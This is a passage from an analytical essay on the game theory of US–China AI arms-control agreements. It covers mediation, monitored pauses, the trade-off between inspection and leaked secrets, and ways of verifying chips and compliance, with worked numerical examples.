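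A state may also be unsure what a settlement would be worth to it. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who goes back and forth between two parties and helps each privately learn that value. In the model, repeated meetings always lead to an efficient settlement, while a single round cannot. Governments that have not yet worked out what they would lose from a limit on AI might benefit from such a process.

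### Arming before the talks

The model of Hörner and colleagues treats the probability that each state is strong as fixed. Meirowitz and colleagues add an earlier stage in which each state can secretly arm at a cost. Talks that make conflict less likely also make arming less risky, so states that expect talks may become stronger, which may lead to more conflict in the end.

Suppose both states in the division example start out weak and can arm, which makes a state strong but lowers its payoff by 0.16. Without communication, two strong states always fight, while a strong state facing a weak one settles for 0.72. If 60% of states arm, a strong state expects 0.528 before subtracting the 0.16, and a weak one expects 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.368. The difference equals the loss from arming, so neither type regrets its choice, and conflict occurs 36% of the time.

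With a mediator, the share of states that arm falls to about 55% and conflict to 27.3%. A weak state now has a chance of getting half even against a strong rival, which reduces the reward for being strong.

Direct talks have the opposite effect. They let some pairs of strong states settle but still give a strong state 0.72 against a weak one. Until about 69% of states are armed, the gain from arming is at least 0.168, which exceeds its cost of 0.16, so every state wants to arm. Above 69%, everyone accepts an even split and arming brings no gain, so no intermediate level of arming is stable. That leaves the grim outcome in which both states arm and fight.

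In a later draft with the same title, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2017) limit the claim to cases where arming is neither very cheap nor very expensive. In those cases, direct talks increase both arming and the overall chance of war.

They also show that a mediator who cares only about the present dispute discourages arming as much as any institution designed to do so, provided that institution has no money or intelligence sources of its own. The scheme that best deters weak states from claiming to be strong is also the one that best deters them from arming.

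As real-world support, the 2016 draft compares civil conflicts between 1989 and 2003. Government armies averaged about 274,000 troops where the parties only negotiated directly and about 124,000 where they had a mediator. This is weak evidence of causation, since governments with large armies may be less willing to accept mediation. Casella and colleagues also urge caution, because the result depends on the same concealment that failed to increase agreement in their experiment.

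In an AI race, arming would mean buying chips, building data centres or training a stronger model before the negotiations begin. If the theory applies to AI, direct negotiations announced a year in advance could speed up the race they are supposed to slow, and confidential mediation would be less likely to do so.

### Who could hold two states' AI secrets

Applying the theory to AI also requires finding a suitable mediator. The mediator in the model is neutral and keeps what it hears confidential. It has no power over either side, but both trust it to draw its proposals at random in the agreed proportions. Meirowitz and colleagues suggest people such as Martti Ahtisaari and Jimmy Carter, or organisations such as the International Crisis Group.

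Such a mediator would need to know little. In the division example, each state reports only whether it is "strong" or "weak", and the risk of breakdown deters it from lying. No state has to hand over model weights, training methods or data centre locations. A small team with no technical staff could do the work, which would reduce the number of people who might leak. A realistic treaty would need more detail, but the reports could still be claims without supporting documents.

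Leaking even one word of a state's report could be dangerous, because a strong state that learned its rival had reported "weak" would refuse an even split. The United States and China would therefore both have strong reasons to spy on the mediator. Each would also worry that the mediator favoured the other, because most governments and international bodies have a stake in which of them leads in AI.

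A computer program might be easier to trust than a person. Cryptographic methods known as secure multi-party computation let two parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. In principle, two governments could use them to run the mediator's scheme without confiding in anyone. The program would end the talks whenever its rules required it, even if a human mediator would be tempted to continue. But it could not stop the governments from talking to each other directly afterwards, and if they expected to do that, weak states would be more willing to bluff.

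In the model, a settlement divides the prize and ends the dispute. A limit on AI would also have to deter secret training runs after the states signed. Whether a person or a program, a mediator who only hears reports could not detect those runs.

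## The view that monitoring can make restraint pay

Supporters of a monitored limit argue that it can deter secret training runs even when states distrust each other. A state will keep to the limit if it expects a breakout, or secret advance after agreeing to hold back, to leave it worse off. More tempting breakouts require more monitoring to deter, and analysts disagree about how tempting a breakout would be.

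### Two accounts of the temptation

Sceptics usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by pressing ahead, whatever its rival does, but both would do better if both held back. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how two countries can get stuck in such a race. In its model, states are more likely to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of hurrying.

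In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which a state wants to advance only if it expects its rival to advance too. The table shows their illustrative payoffs beside those Gan (2026) uses for a prisoner's dilemma in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Payoffs can be compared only within a column.

| What the states do | Payoff to one state in the trust dilemma | Payoff to one state in the prisoner's dilemma |
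|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 2.5 |
| It advances alone | 2 | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 1 | 1.0 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0.6 |

Katzke and Futerman accept the main premise of the case for racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that a nuclear-armed rival would therefore see this as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Better security might stop the rival from stealing the research and keeping pace, but that would give it more reason to attack.

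A state that finished first would have to control a system able to defeat any army. Katzke and Futerman think such a lead could come only from very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop ways to control the system. Whoever controlled it would also have an overwhelming advantage over their own country's institutions. A race would therefore threaten the security and, in the American case, the democracy that it was meant to protect.

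With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state needs very little confidence in its rival for restraint to be the better choice. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability x, holding back is worth 10x and advancing is worth 2x + (1 − x), so holding back is better whenever x is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman therefore think verification could work even if it is "far from perfect". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also describes a trust dilemma, with a smaller gap between the payoffs for mutual restraint (5) and advancing alone (3).

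This argument depends on the payoffs, and Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely any of the three dangers is. A government that expects superintelligence to bring wealth but no decisive military advantage can reject their premise, and would then see much less danger. They also concede that a frightened state might race. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds.

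*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple test of which game the states are in. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0, winning is worth W and a catastrophe costs D. If building the system causes a catastrophe with probability p, advancing alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD. This is negative once p exceeds W/(W + D). If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to remove the temptation to advance alone. The harm from losing the race does not affect this calculation, because the rival is holding back.

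The formulas of Roussel and colleagues also allow for a state that pauses and later wins safely, which makes pausing more attractive. If two equally capable states compete for a winner-takes-all prize, with a 15% risk from racing and little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, they face a prisoner's dilemma when the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

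The game two governments are in therefore depends partly on how much they fear a catastrophe, and each may hide or misjudge that fear. An agreement that holds in a prisoner's dilemma would also hold in a trust dilemma, so the prisoner's dilemma is the better test.

### Gan's monitored pause

In the monitored-pause example, a leading state and a follower consider pausing work on more capable AI while continuing safety research. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance without seeing the other's choice. If only one advances, monitors may find out in time for the other to decide whether to restart its own development or keep waiting.

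Gan builds the payoffs from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each state, and strategic control is worth another 4. The states share control equally if both pause or both race, while an unanswered breakout wins all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives:

- Cooperation: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
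- Unanswered breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Waiting while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

These numbers are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Changing one of them would turn the example into a trust dilemma. If a lone breakout carried a catastrophe risk above 34%, it would be worth less than the 2.5 from cooperation, so neither state would want to advance while the other held back.

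### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Let m be the average number of findings monitors would make each month if a state were cheating. Let w be the response window, the time a state has to answer a rival's breakout before losing its position. Gan sets w at 12 months when the pause begins, although it shrinks later. If the follower breaks out, it starts six months behind but takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. Gan assumes the same window for a breakout by the leader.

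The monitors miss a breakout throughout the window with probability e^(−mw). A breakout that they miss pays 3.2, and one that they catch leads to a race worth 1.0. Each state pays for the monitoring whether or not it cheats, so that cost drops out of the comparison. Keeping the agreement is the better choice if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides gives 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5. Taking logarithms then gives Gan's deterrence bound:

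m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. With a 12-month window, deterring a breakout requires 0.383/12 = 0.0319 findings a month, or about one every 31 months. At that rate, monitors would have a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time.

Such limited monitoring is enough because a cheating state risks more than it can gain. A successful breakout leaves it only 0.7 better off than cooperating, while getting caught leaves it 1.5 worse off. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the odds of success are better than about two to one.

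Each state must also prefer monitored cooperation to racing. Monitoring at rate m lowers each state's payoff by 27m, and cooperation before that deduction is worth 1.5 more than the race, so the participation bound is m ≤ 1.5/27 = 0.0556. The required rate of 0.0319 is below this limit. At that rate, monitoring takes 0.86 from each state's payoff and leaves 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing. The figure of 27 is another assumption. If it were above 47, no level of monitoring would satisfy both bounds, even at the start of the pause.

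A state that broke out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that figure to 10% would require 0.192 findings a month and reduce each state's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even at the highest rate of findings both states would accept, a breakout would succeed about half the time. The scheme can therefore deter a calculating government with roughly these payoffs, but it offers much less protection against one that overrates its ability to hide or cares more about winning.

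Monitoring also does not remove the need for trust altogether. If each state expects the other to cheat, both will, because a state that pauses while its rival cheats gets less on average than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Gan proves that the agreement has a cooperative equilibrium, but the agreement also has this equilibrium in which both states cheat, so it falls short of full implementation.

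Fudenberg and Koh also find that timely information matters in their model of two firms, where progress can stay hidden for a fixed period. At moderate risk, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if that period is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The firms cannot sustain restraint at low risk, even with very short delays, but they can at high risk, however long the delay.

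### When restarting is a credible threat

The penalty for breaking out in Gan's game is that the other state restarts its own programme. A state that has broken out cannot stop again, so its rival must choose between racing, worth 1.0, and waiting, worth 0.6. The threat to restart is credible because the rival does better by racing.

Let Y be the value of survival, Z the value of control and χ the share of control a state expects in a race. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances of catastrophe when one state advances and when both do, and let c and d be the costs of developing and pausing. Restarting is credible if

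(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

The left side is the control the state can expect to recover, allowing for the chance of catastrophe. The right side is the extra cost of development plus the extra danger to survival. In the example, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8. The condition would fail for a state that expected less than a third of control, and its rival could then break out without fear of a response.

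Greater danger can make restraint easier or harder to enforce. If a single state's advance is very dangerous, breaking out becomes less attractive. But if the danger comes mainly from both states advancing, a state that discovers a breakout may prefer to wait rather than restart. With the other numbers unchanged, the threat to restart is no longer credible once the risk in a race exceeds about 53%.

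Gan also considers a scenario in which a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe and a completed 36-month pause carries 2.3%. At first, the leader would rather wait than respond to a breakout by racing, so no amount of monitoring could deter one. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the leader's threat to respond credible. The states would therefore be unable to enforce the pause when they needed it most. The game covers only one round of decisions, so it leaves open whether the states would later cancel a restart and return to the pause.

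### Adding hidden types

The game's main gap is that it includes hidden actions but not hidden types, so each government knows what the other would gain from cooperating, racing or breaking out. Gan analyzes the case where the two states expect unequal shares of control, but both know the shares. Those figures allow a rough extension to a follower that keeps its expectations private, though Gan does not make it.

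Suppose the follower expects either 50% or 40% of control in a race, and only the follower knows which. Gan assumes that a pause preserves the shares of control each state would have in a race. For a follower that expects 40%, cooperation is worth 0.9 × (1 + 1.6) − 0.2 = 2.14 and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 1.6) − 0.8 = 0.76. An unanswered breakout is still worth 3.2. Because this follower has less to lose by cheating, ξ rises to ln(2.44/1.38) = 0.57, and deterring it requires about 0.0475 findings a month (0.57/12).

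Asking the follower its type would not help. Admitting that it expects 40% would bring heavier monitoring and lower its payoff by 0.42, so it would claim to expect 50%. It would then cheat, because under the lighter monitoring a breakout is worth 2.42 to it on average and compliance 2.14. The invented treaty with two caps had the same weakness, because a state could gain by combining a lie with a secret run.

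A reward for honesty would fail too. The reward would have to be at least 0.70 to persuade the weaker type to accept the heavier monitoring and comply. A follower that expected half would then pretend to be weak, since it would lose only 0.42 from the heavier monitoring. To be sure of deterring both types, the agreement has to apply the higher monitoring rate to every follower.

| | Follower expects half of control | Follower expects 40% |
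|---|---|---|
| Monitoring needed to deter it | 0.0319 | 0.0475 |
| Most monitoring it would pay for | 0.0556 | 0.0511 |
| Payoff from complying at 0.0475, after monitoring costs | 1.22 | 0.86 |
| Payoff from the race | 1.00 | 0.76 |

An agreement is still possible, but barely. If the follower might expect less than about 38%, no level of monitoring would both deter it from cheating and make signing better for it than racing. A follower that expected 35% would still sign an agreement with monitoring at 0.0475, because signing and then cheating would be worth 0.81 to it, while racing would be worth only 0.64. Willingness to sign is therefore poor evidence that a follower intends to comply.

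The leader might knowingly sign a treaty that could fail rather than accept the monitoring needed to rule out cheating. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the follower is a weaker type that expects only 40%. Monitoring at 0.0346 would deter the leader and the stronger type of follower from cheating, but not the weaker type. (The rate has to be slightly above 0.0319 because the leader is more tempted to cheat when its rival may be cheating.) The leader would expect 1.40 from this agreement, compared with 1.25 from one with enough monitoring to deter both types. It would prefer the riskier agreement as long as the chance of facing the weaker type was below about 15%.

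The obstacle in this extension is the weaker follower, rather than strong states as in the division example. Strong states are easier to satisfy here partly because the pause preserves their advantage, and partly because Gan's race is so destructive that even a state certain to win it would get only 0.6 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 2.2. A pause with equal shares would give it 2.5 before monitoring costs. These assumptions therefore largely remove the problem of hidden strength.

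### Whether monitors could find a breakout

A 32% chance of detecting a large secret data centre within a year seems a modest target. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That gives only a loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Concealing the equivalent of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would be difficult, according to the same analysis, but nobody can rule it out with full confidence.

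Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because a superintelligence project would currently need huge data centres that rivals could easily observe from outside. They acknowledge that detection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or get the same results with much less computing power. Counting chips and buildings would be less likely to reveal a breakout that relied on better methods than one that relied on more chips.

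Inspectors inside the laboratories might find what outside surveillance misses. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff, ask them about their research and check the hardware by hand. It argues that these simple methods would make it extremely hard to hide an unapproved training run. This argument is more convincing for declared sites than for secret ones, which would have no inspectors.

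None of these proposals gives a measured value for m or its cost, so they cannot show whether a real agreement would satisfy Gan's two bounds. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, a false alarm could restart the race between two states that had both complied, and a true finding from a secret source might not convince anyone else. The monitoring cost of 27 covers only resources such as staff and equipment, not the military and commercial secrets that inspectors might learn while questioning researchers and examining their machines.

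## The view that adequate monitoring reveals too much

Inspectors looking for a secret training run would also see much that has nothing to do with the treaty. Pessimists about inspection think these incidental discoveries are a bigger obstacle to agreement than the cost of employing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, developed the theory behind this view and tested it on conventional weapons and on nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, but not on AI.

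The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could save a great deal by agreeing to arm less. They rarely do, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this cannot be the whole answer, because a government can let inspectors into its factories and bases, even though it can't show them its resolve. If inspectors would catch any violation at once, neither side would need to trust the other. A full explanation therefore has to include why states so often keep inspectors out.

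### The floor and the ceiling

In the model, one state chooses whether to be open or closed, and then whether to arm. Its rival can respond with an arms race, sanctions or an attack. If the state is closed, the rival must rely on spies and satellites. Openness adds inspections, overflights or reports, which make secret arming easier to detect. But it can also improve the rival's prospects in a race or war, because inspectors may learn where defences are weak or recruit informants.

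Without a deal, the arming state stays closed to inspection even though everyone knows it is arming. It does this only to protect its position in a conflict, as the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* explains. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

An invented example, calculated with the model's formulas, shows how the two effects of openness can conflict. Two states value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, and lasting peace is worth a combined 10 to them. A race would be worth 5.5 to the inspecting state and 4 to the arming state, a combined loss of 0.5 compared with peace. A secret arms programme costs 0.2 a year and has a 20% chance of success each year. If it succeeds, the success becomes public at once and the arming state's position becomes worth 7.

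The deal can give the arming state at most 4.5, because the inspecting state would otherwise prefer the race. Discounted by a year, compliance is therefore worth up to 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. Let τ be the chance that the inspecting state detects a secret attempt that has not yet succeeded, in which case a race follows. Cheating is then worth

−0.2 + 0.9[0.2 × 7 + 0.8(4τ + 4.5(1 − τ))] = 4.30 − 0.36τ.

Compliance is the better choice if τ is at least 69%. Coe and Vaynman call this floor the transparency requirement. If spies and satellites alone can bring τ up to this level, the states can make a deal without inspections.

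The ceiling exists because the inspecting state might use what it learns. The arming state can always expel the inspectors and then arm, which is worth −0.2 + 0.9(0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 4) = 3.94. To prevent that, the deal must give it at least 3.94 ÷ 0.9 = 4.38, which leaves at most 5.62 for the inspecting state. If the inspectors' discoveries raise the inspecting state's payoff from a race above 5.62, it would rather use them than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement.

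Suppose the inspecting state can detect 40% of attempts on its own, and each further ten percentage points of detection shifts some of the race payoff from the arming state to the inspecting state:

| Payoff shifted per ten points | Lowest detection that deters cheating | Highest detection that is safe to allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | No limit | Yes |
| 0.02 | 73% | No limit | Yes |
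| 0.03 | 75% | 81% | Yes |
| 0.05 | 79% | 64% | No |

Leakage raises the floor because an inspecting state that expects more from a race has less to offer its rival for complying. Once the shift exceeds about 0.034, the floor lies above the ceiling, so any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating reveals too much to be safe.

The first row illustrates a general result from Coe and Vaynman, who prove that if monitoring leaks nothing of military value, a deal is always possible and monitoring never has to be perfect. However tempting cheating is, an inspected state that started to arm would face the same response as it would without a deal, and both sides would lose the savings from restraint.

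The proof assumes that a state can make only modest progress before its rival reacts. If the programme in the example had a 50% chance of success each year, cheating would be worth 4.75 even if inspectors caught every attempt that had not yet succeeded. The result is therefore less reassuring for AI if a secret project could gain a large lead within weeks.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the conclusions also hold when both states can arm and inspect each other, and that a severe trade-off on either side is enough to prevent a deal. The underlying problem is that the inspecting state cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns.

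### Inspections from the 1920s to Iraq

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers in the Cold War, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. These settings differ in period, weapons and the kind of states involved, and their arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

The Washington and London naval treaties of the interwar years limited large warships but did not provide for inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to monitor them. The same powers never agreed on limits for armies or air forces, because states could quickly turn conscripts and civilian aircraft to military use. Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had shown that inspections could work, and France insisted on them for any wider deal.

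Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and inspectors would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Inspections meant to check Britain's actions would also have revealed its type, a weak state passing as a strong one.

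In 1964, during the Cold War, the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles and bombers at existing levels, with inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet Union rejected inspections, and American officials privately worried that inspections would expose details of American warheads. SALT I, the first agreement to limit the two sides' strategic missile forces, followed in 1972. By then satellites could do the monitoring. They could see launchers but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines.

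The other pair concerns the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and the Americans eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal. Coe and Vaynman recount that critics nicknamed the proposal "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory.

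In the second round the United States suggested continuous monitoring of only one production site. A Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate to measure the second stage without opening the missile's canister. Both sides accepted the scheme knowing that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Even so, Soviet officials later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

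Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The politicians outvoted him. They had come to think the army was mainly protecting itself from embarrassment.

Iraq is the case where no deal emerged. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that concealed weapons work and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, conclude that without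 the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about the war is speculative, since a government already trying to remove Saddam might not have been satisfied with proof that he had disarmed.

### How much the cases prove

Archival evidence strongly suggests that officials took the problem seriously. A 1951 CIA report quoted by Coe and Vaynman warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but increase the risk of revealing sensitive American information. The paired negotiations are also informative because they involve the same two states and similar weapons.

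But other things changed between the talks in each pair. The 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which was reason enough to reject it. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds on intermediate-range missiles. Statements made in negotiations are also unreliable evidence, because a government that plans to cheat also has a reason to complain about spies. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame.

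A few cases also cannot show how often the trade-off is decisive. The 40% figure measures the size of the arms races studied, and nobody knows how much of that spending inspections would have prevented if they had leaked no secrets.

### Where AI fits

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classified 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell their military uses from their civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and inspecting a widely used technology exposes more unrelated secrets.

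| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited access |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Their survey is much broader than the earlier cases, but it relies on their own judgement of each technology, and they do not claim that technology alone decides whether states agree.

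AI in general seems to belong in the dead zone. Katzke and Futerman agree and expect arms control for AI as a whole to fail. They make an exception for a project to build superintelligence, because they think it would be easy to distinguish from civilian work and would not yet be part of the economy. States could reduce the remaining risk by keeping the data centres that train such a system separate from those that run military AI.

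The exception is doubtful if the most advanced commercial models come from the same machines. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a single cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking the size of a training run there could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

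How much access inspectors need depends on where the treaty sets its threshold. Very large data centres, like battleships, are hard to build in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that unconcealed facilities are mostly detectable down to the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips, but much harder to detect below that size. Deliberate concealment might hide sites up to ten times larger. A treaty with a high threshold might therefore need little access, while one with a low threshold would need the kind of access that states have usually refused.

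### Better analysis also means better spying

Coe and Vaynman expect progress in sensing to make arms control easier, because states that can see more from outside need fewer inspections. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, warns that the same progress also makes each disclosure more revealing. He considers a treaty requiring the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. Even summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival that combined these details with satellite images and information about power use and hiring might be able to work out a development schedule. A state must also consider what its rival could extract from stored data with later AI systems.

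Better analysis could help or hurt, depending on which effect is larger. If it raised the payoff shifted in the example from 0.03 to 0.05 per ten points and nothing else changed, no deal would be possible. But a deal would remain possible if the same tools also raised the share of attempts that the inspecting state can detect on its own from 40% to at least 51%. Daley offers no measurements that would show which effect is larger for AI.

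Daley also argues that the floor is partly political. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept rather than a finding from seismology, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests altogether. Daley expects that under an AI treaty, fear of espionage would restrict access and leave more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents would use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would increase the fear of espionage.

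### Whether the stakes justify some leakage

Katzke and Futerman reply that avoiding a race to superintelligence is worth so much that states would tolerate a relatively high risk of exposing secrets. The model gives this argument some support. Suppose the race in the example wasted 0.7 instead of 0.5, with the extra loss shared equally. Even at the highest leakage in the table, the detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 79% to 47%, and the ceiling would disappear.

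High stakes can also make cheating more attractive. If a successful breakout were worth 8 instead of 7, the floor would rise to 91% and the ceiling would fall to 60%, so a deal would again be impossible. The reply works only if superintelligence makes racing more dangerous without making a secret lead much more valuable.

Governments may also see less at stake with AI than with nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that states would probably be less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI, because AI security was a fairly low priority. It added that this might change as the risks became more pressing.

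### Proving compliance and nothing else

A more ambitious reply is to remove the trade-off with methods that disclose only whether a state has complied. An old-fashioned way to do this is to have a neutral inspectorate that sees everything but reports only violations. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would work in principle, but each state would have to trust the inspectors to be impartial and to keep the other side's spies out. Rivals have seldom relied on neutral inspectors. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counted 61 verification arrangements in bilateral agreements and found that in 58 of them the parties inspected each other.

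Cryptography might replace the trusted inspector. An article in Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct without showing the data. The United States and China could then, in principle, check each other's compliance while keeping their secrets. In the model, leakage would fall towards zero and a deal would become possible.

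It is hard to choose a question that such a program can answer. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, suits mathematical claims such as the number of calculations a machine has performed, but whether a model is dangerous is a different kind of question. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers claims that depend on an outside judgement or measurement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. It reports that quick verification of computations that rely on such outside sources has known limits, even when privacy does not matter.

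*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor for questions of this kind. The auditor works inside a protected part of a processor, examines the private files, and issues a signed verdict without releasing the files. A cap on the number of questions limits what a hostile examiner could extract to about 80 bits a session. That is roughly ten characters of text, but more than enough to give the location of a secret data centre to within a square metre. In one version of the system, the company that supplies the AI model also sees some of the data. China would find this hard to accept from an American company, as would the United States from a Chinese one.

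Practical designs still rely on cruder methods than zero-knowledge proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes tapping the network connections of AI servers, repeating some of the computations as a check, and controlling what information leaves the audit. The design would switch to zero-knowledge proofs only if they become viable.

Experiments on how much such methods leak have been small. Daley cites recent work that demonstrates a way to measure and reduce leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He gives no figures for the leakage that remained, and he cautions that success on such tasks does not show that a whole treaty system would be safe against a hostile state. He wants both sides to test candidate systems together before their negotiating positions harden, and he wants the inspected state to be able to check what the monitors collected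 and kept.

The scanner at the Soviet missile factory worked because a single physical measurement separated a banned missile from a permitted one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable test for harmful behaviour, and that attempts to read a model's inner workings do not yet produce evidence all experts would accept. A cap on computing power is closer to the missile case, because chips and electricity can be measured. But as Daley notes, more efficient training could let a state stay under the cap and still build the kind of system it was meant to prevent.

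## Can states prove their capabilities and compliance?

The proof a treaty needs depends on how states would benefit from lying about their capabilities. During bargaining, a weak state gains by exaggerating them, as in the division example. Once a cap applies, a strong state has reason to understate its capabilities, because it can keep using whatever it hides. The same government may therefore want to exaggerate its capabilities before signing and hide them afterward.

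Evidence is much more effective against exaggeration than concealment. A state can demonstrate an ability by using it, for example by having a model solve hard problems that its rival has chosen, which a state without such a model could not do. Proving that it lacks an ability is harder, because a state with an excellent model could fail the test on purpose. To prove that it has no such model, a state would have to allow inspection of every place where one might be.

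If strong states in the division example could prove their strength without giving anything up, the obstacle to a guaranteed agreement would disappear. A treaty could give a strong state 0.72 against a weak rival and split the prize evenly between equals. In every pairing, each state would do at least as well as it would by fighting, and no weak state could get the larger share by bluffing. The impossibility theorem assumes that states can make claims about their strength but cannot prove them. In practice, states do give something up when they demonstrate their strength. A hacking tool, for instance, loses much of its value once the rival has seen it work.

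### When some lies are impossible

The revelation principle in its basic form assumes that every type of state can make any claim, so hard evidence complicates it. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, worked out when the principle still holds even though the messages someone can send depend on their true type.

In one hypothetical case, three states hold 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 AI chips. Each can hide up to 100,000 chips but cannot show chips it does not have. The largest holder can pass for the middle one, and the middle one for the smallest, but the largest cannot pass for the smallest. The drafters want strict inspections for the largest holder and light ones for the other two, but every state prefers light inspections.

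If the treaty grants light inspections to any state that declares 200,000 chips or fewer, the largest state hides a third of its chips and qualifies. If the limit is 100,000 instead, the middle state hides half its chips and qualifies, but the largest cannot hide enough. Each state then gets the treatment the drafters intended, but only because the middle one lies. No treaty under which every state tells the truth can achieve this, because the largest state could copy the middle one's honest declaration and get light inspections too.

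Green and Laffont's condition rules out such cases by requiring that if one type can pass for a second, and the second can pass for a third, the first can also pass for the third. When this condition holds, theorists can still confine their search to truthful mechanisms. Otherwise, a treaty might work even if no truthful one does.

A treaty that requires law-abiding states to hide chips would be hard to defend and would give those states practice in hiding them. The drafters would do better to reduce the number of chips a state can hide. If no state could hide 100,000 chips, the largest state could no longer pretend to be the middle one, and the simple rule would work.

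### What a refusal to disclose reveals

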